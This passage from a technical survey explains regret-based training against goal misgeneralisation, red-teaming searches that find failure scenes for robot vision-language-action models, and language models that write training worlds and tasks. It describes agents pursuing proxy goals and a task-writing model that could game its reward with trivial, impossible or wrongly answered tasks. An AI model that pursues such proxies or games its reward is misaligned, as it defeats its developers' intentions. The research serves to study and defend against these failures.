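then some policy is within ε of the best average return in training, pursues the proxy perfectly in use, and loses more than βC there on average. The proof builds a policy like the corner policy. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing worlds and at most 1 in each distinguishing world, so its average loss in training is at most α. With one distinguishing maze in 1,000, training that gets within 0.01 of the maximum can therefore end with a mouse that runs to the corner.

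The corresponding result for regret does not depend on α. If training brings the largest regret over all worlds to within ε of its minimum, then

average regret in use ≤ largest regret in any world ≤ ε

The first inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the maximum. The second holds because an agent that can see the whole maze could in principle play every maze perfectly, so the minimum is zero. With ε at 0.01, the mouse loses at most 0.01 on average in use, however often the cheese is away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy can be within ε of the best under every possible mixture of these worlds only if its largest regret is at most ε.

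The second theorem assumes a search that always finds the worst world. If the search finds worlds whose regret is within η of the worst, the bound becomes ε + η. A search that misses all the distinguishing worlds may have an η close to 1, in which case the bound guarantees little or nothing.

### Experiments with a mouse

The researchers built three environments on a 13 × 13 grid, with a wall in each free cell with probability 25%.

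| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing worlds | Distinguishing worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

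The classification is approximate, particularly in Keys and Chests. Each chest takes one key, so collecting every key makes sense when there are three keys and ten chests, but when there are ten keys and three chests, most keys are useless and fetching them delays the reward.

The share of distinguishing worlds in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The researchers compared domain randomisation with robust replay and ACCEL, the two regret-based methods described earlier. They tested each regret-based method with two estimates of regret. One resembles MaxMC and uses the agent's best return in that world. The other uses the true maximum return, which a path-finding program computes for every maze. Few real tasks have such a program, so the second estimate shows how well the search could work with near-perfect information.

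Agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the proxy until the share of distinguishing worlds reached about 10% in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. These agents were still capable, since they did well in non-distinguishing worlds and reliably reached the corner or the dish in distinguishing ones.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method trained agents to go to the cheese when 1% of the mazes were distinguishing, and some did so at much lower shares. ACCEL with the true maximum worked in all three environments at every share above zero. The reported settings imply that a run of 200 million steps draws about 1.6 million mazes from the generator. If one in 100,000 were distinguishing, ACCEL would have received about 16 mazes with the cheese away from the corner. Domain randomisation would have received about 1,600 at one in 1,000, yet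 its agents still went to the corner. ACCEL needs fewer because it keeps useful mazes and makes altered copies of them.

Training for longer is a weaker remedy. In Cheese on a Dish, at a share of one in 1,000, domain randomisation gradually stopped producing agents that went for the dish as training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomisation still did worse than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

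Searching for worlds with low return instead of high regret failed, as it had for Dennis and colleagues. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the mazes in the buffer were unsolvable in most runs, and the agents did badly even with the cheese in the corner.

### Why training favours the proxy

The first theorem shows only that training can end with the proxy. Whether it does depends on which goal the network learns more easily, and in Cheese on a Dish, the dish was made easier to detect. The agent's input was a set of grids, each showing one kind of object, and six identical grids showed the dish while only one showed the cheese. With a single dish grid, even domain randomisation was fairly robust when the share of distinguishing worlds was low. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the proxy is easier to detect, but gives little idea of how often proxies are easier to detect in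 practice. The number of dish grids made little difference to how strongly the search favoured distinguishing worlds.

Pursuing a proxy can also be a normal stage of learning. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed straight for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. It went directly to the cheese only in a third stage. The researchers' theory predicts this order, from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. If worlds that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are rare, the last stage adds very little to the average return, so training may end before the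 agent reaches it.

### When the search cannot help

Selecting worlds by regret can find a distinguishing world only if the generator or the edits can produce one. Replay cannot find one if the original distribution contains none. The main version of ACCEL couldn't either, because its edits changed walls and starting positions but never moved the cheese out of the corner. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that put the cheese in a random cell, ACCEL prevented the wrong goal even with no distinguishing worlds in the original distribution. A better training method does not help if no training world distinguishes the goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a proof that if two goals have the same optimal policies in every training world, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one.

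A generator may also produce only mild cases. In a further experiment, the cheese could leave the corner but had to stay within a small square around it. Domain randomisation failed for every size of square tested. Agents trained with the regret-based methods found the displaced cheese, and in some cases they could also find it elsewhere in the maze.

The reward must also be right in the distinguishing worlds, which developers are least likely to have checked because they are unusual by definition. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that designers choose a reward because it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. A designer who had only seen cheese in the corner might well write a reward for reaching the corner. A mouse that ran to the corner would have zero regret in every maze, while one that went to the cheese would have high regret whenever the cheese was elsewhere.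 The search would find those mazes and train the mouse out of the behaviour the designer wanted.

One remedy is for a person to inspect the unusual worlds. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method by He and Dragan (2021) in which a program searches for an edge case where the stated reward fails, so that the designer can revise the reward. This search could run before a regret-based curriculum, but the designer must be able to recognise the failure.

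Even with the right worlds and the right reward, training can fail if the regret estimate is too low in the worlds that expose the wrong goal. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL worked when it used the true maximum return, but did worse than domain randomisation when it estimated the maximum from the agent's own best return. An agent in a maze with only three chests rarely gets a high return by chance, so its best return stays low and the estimated regret is too small. ACCEL then filled its buffer with copies of the wrong mazes, and the poor estimate misled it more than it misled robust replay.

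Learnability might have a similar weakness, because it is zero for a distinguishing maze in which the agent always runs to the corner and never reaches the cheese. Agents sometimes reach the cheese by accident, which would raise the score a little. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test learnability, so how much this matters is unknown.

The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see the whole world. Beukman and colleagues showed that a search can then keep choosing worlds whose regret no training can remove. If the worst mixture of worlds has an unavoidable regret of 0.5 and the worlds in use have none, the bound on the loss in use rises from ε to ε + 0.5. The agent could keep a proxy goal and lose up to half the available return without increasing its largest regret.

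### Looking for the wrong goal in a finished agent

The same search can run against a frozen agent. Random tests from the training distribution would be nearly useless because they would include so few distinguishing mazes.

But these mazes are rare only because the training generator seldom makes them. The corner is one of 169 cells, so a tester who places the cheese at random will put it somewhere else more than 99% of the time. The tester hardly needs an optimiser in this environment, but does need to let the cheese's position vary. A tester who treats that position as a fixed part of the game will find nothing, however long the search runs.

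High regret shows that the agent did badly in a world, but not why. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the 2022 formal definition of goal misgeneralisation leaves "low reward" undefined. Regret supplies a definition, but a mouse that gets stuck behind a wall can have the same regret as one that runs to the corner. The tester can tell these cases apart by also scoring each run on the proxy goal, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did with their trained agents. A low score on the intended goal with a high score on the proxy suggests a wrong goal, while low scores on both suggest a lack of skill.

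This requires a guess at the proxy, and the first guess may be wrong. The CoinRun agents might have been running to the right or to the end wall, and both goals produce the same behaviour in an ordinary level. Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. But its value network gave its highest values just before the wall, so the policy and the value network had learned different proxies.

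An optimiser could search for such worlds by maximising the difference between the behaviours expected under two candidate goals. The agent's actual behaviour would then be evidence against one of the goals. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies a closely related problem, in which an observer chooses the environments where an agent acts and infers its reward function from its behaviour.

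A tester can try every pair of candidates if there are few enough. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the agents again with a different object. After training, they put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. Each agent ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

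The choices were surprisingly consistent, given that nothing in training required the agents to rank unfamiliar objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. A tester could therefore run some of the pairs and predict most of the others, which would save a lot of time when there are hundreds of objects.

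The features that agents follow are harder to predict from one study to the next. Brown and Young's agents generally followed shape more than colour. In an earlier maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It favoured colour, choosing the gem 89% of the time. Both studies trained agents on images of mazes, yet their results differed, so a tester shouldn't assume that a proxy found in one agent will turn up in another.

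Brown and Young also found that the first object's features still influenced agents after the second round of training, even when the second object did not share them. A test based only on the latest reward would leave those features out. Test worlds for an agent trained in stages should therefore include things it was rewarded for earlier.

An agent may also have only partly learned the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran their agents in 122 versions of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Some agents reached the cheese in most positions but failed in the others. If an agent fails in five of the 122, a test of ten random positions has about a 65% chance of missing all five. A tester can try all 122 positions, but when the walls and the starting point also vary, there are too many combinations to try, and a search guided by regret becomes useful again.

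## Finding and repairing the failures of robot models

The agents in the earlier sections mostly learned from reward, whereas most current models for robot arms learn mainly from demonstrations. People operate a robot by remote control, and the model learns to predict the operator's next movements from camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the bowl next to the plate". Researchers call such a model a vision-language-action model. A failure search needs only a frozen policy and a record of which runs succeeded, so the same search works on these models.

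Q-DEG, the method in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, searches for table-top scenes in which a vision-language-action model often fails, then fine-tunes the model on its successful attempts in those scenes. This fine-tuning is imitation learning, like most of these models' earlier training, whereas the World Agent's racers learned caution through reinforcement learning.

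### Keeping the instruction true

Each world is a simulated table with objects on it, which Q-DEG describes with 25 numbers. These numbers set the positions of the objects, the position and angle of the camera, the position of the light, and the colours of the table background and the reflections. CMA-ES proposes eight scenes at a time, starting near the default scene.

Moving objects can make the instruction false. If the search puts the bowl at the far end of the table, no bowl is "next to the plate", and a model that fails to pick one up has made no mistake. Q-DEG therefore repairs each proposal before running it, using a solver that finds the nearest valid scene:

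minimise ‖θ′ − θ‖², subject to the spatial relations in the instruction

where θ is the proposed scene and θ′ the repaired one. Suppose the bowl is 30 cm from the plate and "next to" means within 10 cm. The solver moves each of them 10 cm towards the other, because squared distances make one long move cost more than two short ones. It leaves the light and the camera alone. The size of the correction also counts against the scene's score, which steers CMA-ES towards proposals that need no repair.

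Fontaine and colleagues used a similar solver to make kitchens playable. Q-DEG's solver preserves the meaning of a sentence but doesn't guarantee that the task is possible. For example, the bowl may be next to the plate but outside the camera's view.

Other searches need different constraints. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for object shapes that a robot cannot handle. Its optimiser moves a few points on the surface of a screwdriver or a USB plug, holds others fixed and bends the rest smoothly. An optional limit on the average movement keeps the new shape close to the original. *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* (2026) searches for instructions that describe the task accurately but still make the robot fail.

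### Scoring a scene from four runs

The robot model attempts each scene four times. The scene's score is the share of runs that fail, or zero if all four fail, so the highest possible score is 0.75, for one success in four. Scoring total failure as zero steers the search away from impossible scenes and suits the repair, which needs at least one successful run to copy.

With so few runs, the rule also penalises scenes that are possible but very hard. If the true failure rate is f, all four runs fail with probability f⁴, and the average score is

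f − f⁴

The score is 0.29 for a scene with a failure rate of 30%, but only 0.24 for one with a failure rate of 90%. It peaks at a failure rate of about 63%, so it is more like learnability, which peaks at 50%, than like the failure rate itself.

### An archive sorted by activations

Q-DEG sorts its quality-diversity archive by how the robot model represents each scene. At the start of each run, the program records the activations in the layer just before the model chooses its actions, which number between 1,024 and 4,096 depending on the model. Principal component analysis reduces them to the two combinations that vary most between scenes, and the program places each scene in a 100 × 100 grid according to these two values. The two combinations capture only about half of the variation, so scenes that the model represents quite differently can share a cell.

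The search rewards CMA-ES for the amount by which a scene's score exceeds a threshold t for its cell. The threshold starts at zero and moves a tenth of the way towards any higher score:

t ← 0.9t + 0.1 × max(score, t)

If the first scene in a cell scores 0.75, it receives the full 0.75 as credit. After ten such scenes the threshold is about 0.49, so the next receives only 0.26, which steers CMA-ES elsewhere. If no new scene beats its threshold, the search picks an occupied cell and restarts from the worst scene there.

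To repair the model, Q-DEG takes each scene with both successes and failures and keeps only the shortest successful run, because several different solutions to the same scene could teach the model contradictory movements. It then adds 10% of the original training data to limit forgetting and trains the model to copy the recorded actions.

### Results for three models

Zhao and colleagues tested three models, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on ten pick-and-place tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. They compared Q-DEG against random changes near the default scene and against plain CMA-ES, which maximised the failure score without an archive. Each method had 3,200 runs, enough to test 800 scenes.

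All three methods found hundreds of scenes in which a model sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded. Random changes caused few failures in the two stronger models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. For π0.5, the hardest model to make fail, Q-DEG found more mixed scenes than plain CMA-ES, probably because it could build on varied scenes to find others. For the other two models, plain CMA-ES found about as many mixed scenes as Q-DEG, but they clustered around a few arrangements. Measured with a separate image-recognition network, Q-DEG's scenes were also more visually varied for all three models.

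The researchers held out a fifth of each method's scenes for testing. The table shows success rates before and after fine-tuning on each method's successful runs. "Hard" is the average over the three sets of held-out scenes.

| Model and test | Before | Random | CMA-ES | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST, default | 97% | 69% | 83% | 90% |
| π0-FAST, hard | 37% | 43% | 33% | 45% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, default | 96% | 95% | 87% | 94% |
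| OpenVLA-OFT, hard | 50% | 62% | 58% | 74% |
| π0.5, default | 98% | 86% | 94% | 96% |
| π0.5, hard | 57% | 63% | 74% | 76% |

Q-DEG had the highest average on hard scenes for every model, though by varying margins. The largest gain was for π0.5 on Q-DEG's own scenes, from 38% to 82%. Those scenes came from the same search as the training scenes, so results on another method's scenes are better evidence that the repair generalises. On the scenes from plain CMA-ES, Q-DEG raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 46% to 76%, while training on CMA-ES's runs raised it only to 48%. For π0.5, CMA-ES did better on these scenes, reaching 69% compared with 58% for Q-DEG. π0-FAST improved by less than two percentage points on both CMA-ES's and Q-DEG's scenes, and nearly all of its gain came from the random scenes.

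Every repair also made the models worse at the default tasks. With Q-DEG, π0-FAST's failure rate on these tasks rose from 3% to 10%, although Zhao and colleagues call Q-DEG's loss minor. On the figures in the table, Q-DEG's repair raises the overall success rate only if hard scenes make up more than about 9% of use for OpenVLA-OFT, 13% for π0.5 and 49% for π0-FAST.

To run a test on a real arm, the researchers built simulated copies of two bowl-grasping tasks and trained a version of π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations of each. They then used the simulation to find and repair the model's failures. For comparison, the unrepaired model received the same amount of extra training on the original demonstrations. Each version attempted each task 20 times on the real arm, and the one repaired with Q-DEG did best. The others often moved to the same wrong places, such as an empty area beside the bowl.

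An attempt counted as a success if the gripper got around the rim of the right bowl within three minutes, so the test measured reaching more than grasping. With 20 attempts, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The experiment suggests that training on varied simulated scenes helps on a real table. The researchers did not rebuild the scenes that the search had found, so the experiment does not show whether those particular failures happen in reality.

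### Scenes the model never solves

Zhao and colleagues also tried drawing all 25 numbers uniformly from their full ranges. The models failed consistently in most of these scenes. Of 800 scenes, an average of 0 gave mixed results for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5.

The ranges were the same for all three models, so π0.5's successes show that at least a fifth of such scenes were solvable. A better model could therefore probably have solved many of the scenes that π0-FAST never solved. Q-DEG scores those scenes zero, so a tester would lose them. Mead and colleagues' similar rule for mazes has the same effect.

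More runs would recover some of these scenes. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 66% chance of failing all four runs, but only a 19% chance of failing all 16. Evaluators could also run the other two models as reference policies and keep any scene that at least one of them solves. If no model solves it, a person could try to operate the simulated arm using only the model's camera images. A success would prove that the scene is solvable and provide a demonstration for the repair.

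Uniform sampling was a better source of training data for π0.5 than its low yield suggests. Fine-tuning the model on successful runs from uniform sampling raised its average on the hard scenes from 57% to 70%, about two thirds of the gain from Q-DEG. Q-DEG's search was much more important for π0-FAST, because uniform sampling gave that model nothing to learn from.

### Whether simulated failures happen on real robots

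Goel and colleagues tested their shapes on a real arm. Success fell from 90% on the original object to as little as 22.5% on a shape found by the search. They repaired the policy with reinforcement learning in simulation, which raised its success on the real shape to as much as 90%. The recovery also shows that the robot could handle the shape.

Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, checked simulated passes as well as failures. Their search adds small patches of noise to the camera image of a rover, to make it drive off its course. They chose 60 sets of patches, half of which had made the simulated rover fail, and tried each once on the real rover. Two simulated runs of each gave 120 comparisons:

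| | Real rover failed | Real rover finished |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover failed | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover finished | 28 | 31 |

The real rover failed in 95% of the comparisons where the simulated rover failed, and in 47% of those where the simulated rover finished. In this experiment, a simulated failure was good evidence of a real one, but a simulated pass was very weak evidence that the real rover would finish.

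The 95% may be unusually high because the search never ran the simulator. It maximised the change in the steering network's output on a set of images, and the researchers simulated only the results. A search that runs the simulator can find failures that depend on that simulator's peculiarities. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, looked for roads on which lane-keeping software lets the car leave its lane. When they searched with one simulator, on average only 47% of the failures also occurred in other simulators. Running every road in two simulators during the search, and favouring roads on which they agreed, raised this to 70%. Agreement is still weaker evidence than a real test, since two simulators can be wrong in the same way.

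*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three physics simulators with 1,115 runs on a real arm. The researchers ranked five robot models by success rate under four kinds of change. The table gives the correlation between the simulated and real rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| What changed | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
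|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Layout | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Wording | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.5 | – | 0.7 |

These figures are rough because, with only five models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers a perfect score to 0.9. Even so, a simulator can be reliable for one kind of change and useless for another.

An optimiser also depends on the simulator correctly ranking which changes harm performance most. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects harmed performance most, followed by new layouts. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena new layouts were far more harmful than unfamiliar objects, so a search there would concentrate on layouts. Q-DEG varies the position of objects but not the objects themselves, so it would miss the kind of change that was most harmful on the real arm.

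Fine-tuning the robot models on a few simulated demonstrations made REALM's results more realistic, raising its average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the models adapted so closely to the simulator that their sensitivity to different changes matched reality less well than before tuning.

### Video models as test environments

Building a physics simulation of every object and room takes a lot of work. A video world model avoids this by predicting the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's movements. The robot model acts on the predicted images, and the cycle repeats.

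Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team adapted its Veo video generator to predict how well robot models perform. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares these predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. Veo ranked eight versions of a robot model accurately, although its predicted success rates were too low. The team also used an image editor to add new objects and backgrounds to photographs of real scenes. For one version, Veo correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to pick up would reduce performance the most, followed by a new background, and that extra toys on the table would reduce it the least.

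The team then used a language model to help generate hazardous scenes. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still inside when told to close the laptop. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same. This is strong evidence that the two failures are real, but the examples do not show how many of Veo's other predicted failures are false.

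Other video models also agree well with real tests on average. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six robot models, and *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88 for a varied set of policies. *RoboWorld* (2026) used 100 hours on an advanced GPU to closely reproduce a real-world ranking of eight models. But the agreement can be fragile. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some video models ranked two robot models in the wrong order when the video models generated images in only two steps to save computation.

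A correlation across robot models is weak evidence that a failure search will work. The search compares *scenes* for a single robot model, so it needs the video model to predict which small changes turn success into failure. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven video models. It used a physics simulator as the reference and selected 60 pairs of similar scenes where a robot model's success rate differed sharply between the two. The video models underestimated the difference in 95% of the comparisons.

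In one case, turning a bottle from 60 to 80 degrees cut the robot's success from 100% to 0%. Four video models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. On a second set of 60 pairs of scenes, from LIBERO, no video model identified the worse scene more than 18% of the time for any kind of change, counting ties as wrong. Some predicted failure in both scenes, which leaves an optimiser with no difference to guide its search.

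Video models can also misidentify the cause of a failure. When a robot had to arrange three blocks by size, 66% of the reference runs failed as it grasped the small block. In one video model, this figure was 6%, and most of the failures happened later, when the robot put a block down. An engineer who relied on that model would have collected demonstrations of the wrong movement.

### Searching for the simulator's mistakes

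The score that an optimiser sees has two parts:

M_sim(w) = M(w) + e(w)

where M is the robot's real failure rate in scene w, M_sim the simulated one, and e the simulator's error. Suppose scene A has a real failure rate of 0.6 and an error of 0.05, while scene B has a real failure rate of 0.2 and an error of 0.7. The search returns scene B, with a simulated failure rate of 0.9. Errors that cancel out in an average over random scenes therefore do not cancel in a search, because it selects the scenes where they are largest.

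Veo sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere while the gripper is handling another one. A search for failures could learn to produce scenes that trigger this error. Q-DEG's zero score would remove a scene if the error made every run fail, but not if it made only three out of four fail.

Many video models err in the other direction, by making tasks too easy. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two video models overestimated success, especially for weaker versions of a robot model. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that tasks tended to be easier in video models than on the real robot. These errors are harder to catch in testing, because testers discover a false failure when they try the scene on a robot but are unlikely to recheck a scene that the search skipped as easy.

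False successes are especially harmful if training also takes place inside the video model. *WoVR* (2026) describes how small errors accumulate over a long run until the video shows a success that could not have happened, and reinforcement learning then rewards the robot for it. Its method starts some runs close to the decisive moments of a task, such as a grasp, so errors have less time to build up. Imitation has a similar weakness, since Q-DEG would copy a grasp that worked only because of a flaw in the simulated physics.

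*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, recommends testing video models by checking whether an optimised policy can exploit their errors. The corresponding test for a failure search would involve replaying, on a real robot, a sample of the scenes it found and some that it had scored as easy. The easy-scored scenes are necessary because they can also contain failures, as they did for 28 of the 86 real failures in Sohail and colleagues' experiment.

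## Worlds written by language models for language-model agents

Most of the searches so far choose inputs for a generator that a person wrote. If nobody programmed doors into a maze generator, no setting of its inputs will produce a door. A language model can rewrite the generator itself, adding doors, keys and new rules. It can also describe a situation in prose for another language model to act in.

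In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, a language model writes levels of the survival game Craftax as Python programs. Each program sets the terrain, the items the agent starts with and even the rules of combat. It lays out new terrain in every episode, so it is really a small world generator. Agents trained on these levels as well as the full game had a mean return 17% higher than agents trained with the best earlier method. They also won some late-game fights that agents trained with earlier methods always lost.

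CMA-ES can't search this space, because a program is not a fixed list of numbers and changing one character may stop it from running. The language model reads an existing program and the agent's results, then proposes an edited version instead of adding random noise.

A generated world can run without errors and still not be useful. The Craftax method tests each new level with a short run and discards any that crash, but a level that passes may still have a goal the agent can't reach. The agent may also ignore the goal, because Craftax rewards simple actions such as eating. The language model would then mistake the level for one that is too hard. To prevent this, the researchers added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average return in the full game.

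No program can check whether a story about a hospital is plausible, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge it. In their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) conclude that checks of correctness are well established, but that researchers have studied diversity, complexity and realism much less.

### COvolve

Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, had GPT-5.2 write both the worlds and the policies. The policies are ordinary Python code, with no neural network. The researchers used grid mazes, flat arenas with obstacles, and a simulated town with traffic. Starting from a simple world, each round has four steps:

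1. The model writes several edited versions of the best current policy. The version that succeeds most often in the newest world joins the collection.
2. Every policy runs in every world for 100 episodes, and the success rates fill a payoff table.
3. A solver finds the mixture of policies with the highest worst-case success rate over the worlds in the table.
4. The model writes several edited versions of the newest world. The one where the mixture does worst joins the collection.

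The mixture guards against forgetting, since a policy rewritten for a new world may start to fail in an old one. Suppose there are two policies and two worlds:

| Policy | World 1 | World 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| New | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Each half the time | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Old ⅓, new ⅔ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the agent uses the old policy with probability p, its success rate is 0.4 + 0.6p in World 1 and 0.8 − 0.6p in World 2. Since raising p increases the first rate and lowers the second, the worst-case rate is highest when the two are equal, at p = ⅓, which is the mixed Nash equilibrium. Every row of the table averages 0.6, so in this example mixing improves only the worst case.

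The fourth step searches for a world where the mixture does badly. Suppose the old policy succeeds 30% of the time in candidate X and the new one 60%, while in candidate Y the old policy succeeds 90% of the time and the new one 10%. The mixture succeeds 50% of the time in X and 37% in Y, so the search keeps Y, where the policy that the mixture uses most does badly.

The agent draws its policy at the start of each episode without looking at the world. If it could tell the two worlds apart, it could use the old policy in World 1, where it succeeds 100% of the time, and the new one in World 2, where it succeeds 80% of the time. This should be possible in mazes where the agent sees the whole grid. Mixing is also unnecessary if the newest policy handles all the old worlds. In the main maze run, the latest policy had the highest average of any single policy, probably because it plans complete routes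 with A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, and keeps track of keys and doors.

Sygkounas and colleagues report one run in detail because each run produces different worlds and averaging over them would mean little. In that run, the latest policies performed worse than before in some earlier worlds, while the mixture maintained its performance. Sygkounas and colleagues also tested the policies in standard worlds that were not part of the search. The table shows success rates averaged over two runs.

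| Test world | Latest policy | Equal mixture | Equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a key and a door | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Driving in a new town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The test mazes are simpler than the ones the search produced, so they can't show whether the equilibrium is better than the latest policy. In the new town the equilibrium was ahead by nine percentage points, but two runs are too few to rule out chance.

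Gradually increasing the difficulty seems to matter more. GPT-5.2 consistently failed when it had to write a policy directly for the hardest world. The better of two neural-network agents solved 69% of the starting mazes, but neither agent solved either of two later ones.

COvolve looks for worlds with low success rates. Other methods that did this often produced impossible worlds, so COvolve uses checks that the language model must leave unchanged. In mazes, a search must find a route that takes account of keys and locked doors. In arenas, a similar check enlarges each obstacle by the agent's radius, so that the agent fits through every gap on the route. For traffic, the prompt requires that no other road user force a collision, which is harder to verify than a route through a maze. COvolve would favour an impossible driving world if one were generated, because agents would always fail in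 it.

For the arenas and the town, the prompt also includes the current policies, so the model can look for weaknesses in their code, whereas CMA-ES receives only a score. In one driving world, the model placed a car to the right of the agent's car, apparently to confuse the policy.

### Training on tasks the agent sometimes solves

A language-model agent works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine and reading the results. Researchers often train such agents with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task several times and learns from how each attempt compares with the group's average. If every attempt gets the same reward, there is nothing to learn. With success rate p and eight attempts, the chance of mixed results is

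1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 99% when p is 0.5, 57% when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 8% when p is 0.01. Learnability is highest for tasks of medium difficulty for much the same reason.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, trained a second language model to write such tasks. Its reward for a batch of variations on a task is

exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²)

where p̂ is the share of the batch that the agent solves and β sets how sharply the reward falls away from 0.5. The agent's success rate on the generated tasks began at 14%, then stayed between about 40% and 60% for most of training, even as the tasks came to need longer answers.

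Both models started as Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The agent's average score over five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 53.6. It improved most on household tasks described in text, from 14.2 to 54.5, and least on travel planning, from 14.3 to 16.6. But the starting model had none of this training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting the tasks. A better baseline is a task writer that kept producing new tasks but never learned from the agent's results, which GenEnv beat by 12.3%.

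The task writer gets the maximum reward for a batch in which half the tasks are trivial and half are impossible, although the agent can learn little from any of them. The writer can also supply the reference answers. If half of those are wrong, a perfect agent scores 0.5 and the writer again gets full reward. Guo and colleagues check that outputs are well formed and that the scoring code runs, but these checks would not catch a wrong answer.

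People can avoid wrong answers by writing the generators themselves. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 generators by hand, each with a program that checks answers. A Sudoku generator, for example, blanks out cells in a complete grid and checks the model's answer against the rules. Every generator starts at its easiest level and adds a harder one whenever the model solves at least 90% of the problems at the current hardest level. It also drops easy levels as it adds harder ones.

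Zeng and colleagues used adaptive difficulty to train a small reasoning model that was no longer improving much under its earlier training. Its average score over six benchmarks rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training added only 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computation. The new training also introduced 400 new kinds of problem, so adaptive difficulty may not explain the whole gain. In a separate test on a single problem generator, adaptive difficulty worked better than fixed difficulty ranges.

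The similarly named *CoEvolve* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures more clearly what feedback from the agent adds. It looks for tasks that the agent used to solve and now fails, tasks that it solves only sometimes, and runs with unusual sequences of actions. A language model explores the software around these weak points, writes new tasks with solutions, and runs the solutions to check them. The table shows average success rates on two tool-use benchmarks for a model with four billion parameters.

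| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 21.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of generated tasks | 43.3% |
| With more tasks from random exploration | 45.4% |
| With tasks aimed at the agent's weaknesses | 49.4% |

Most of the 28-point headline gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning. Aiming the new tasks at the agent's weaknesses added a useful four points over random exploration.

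### Building three-dimensional worlds

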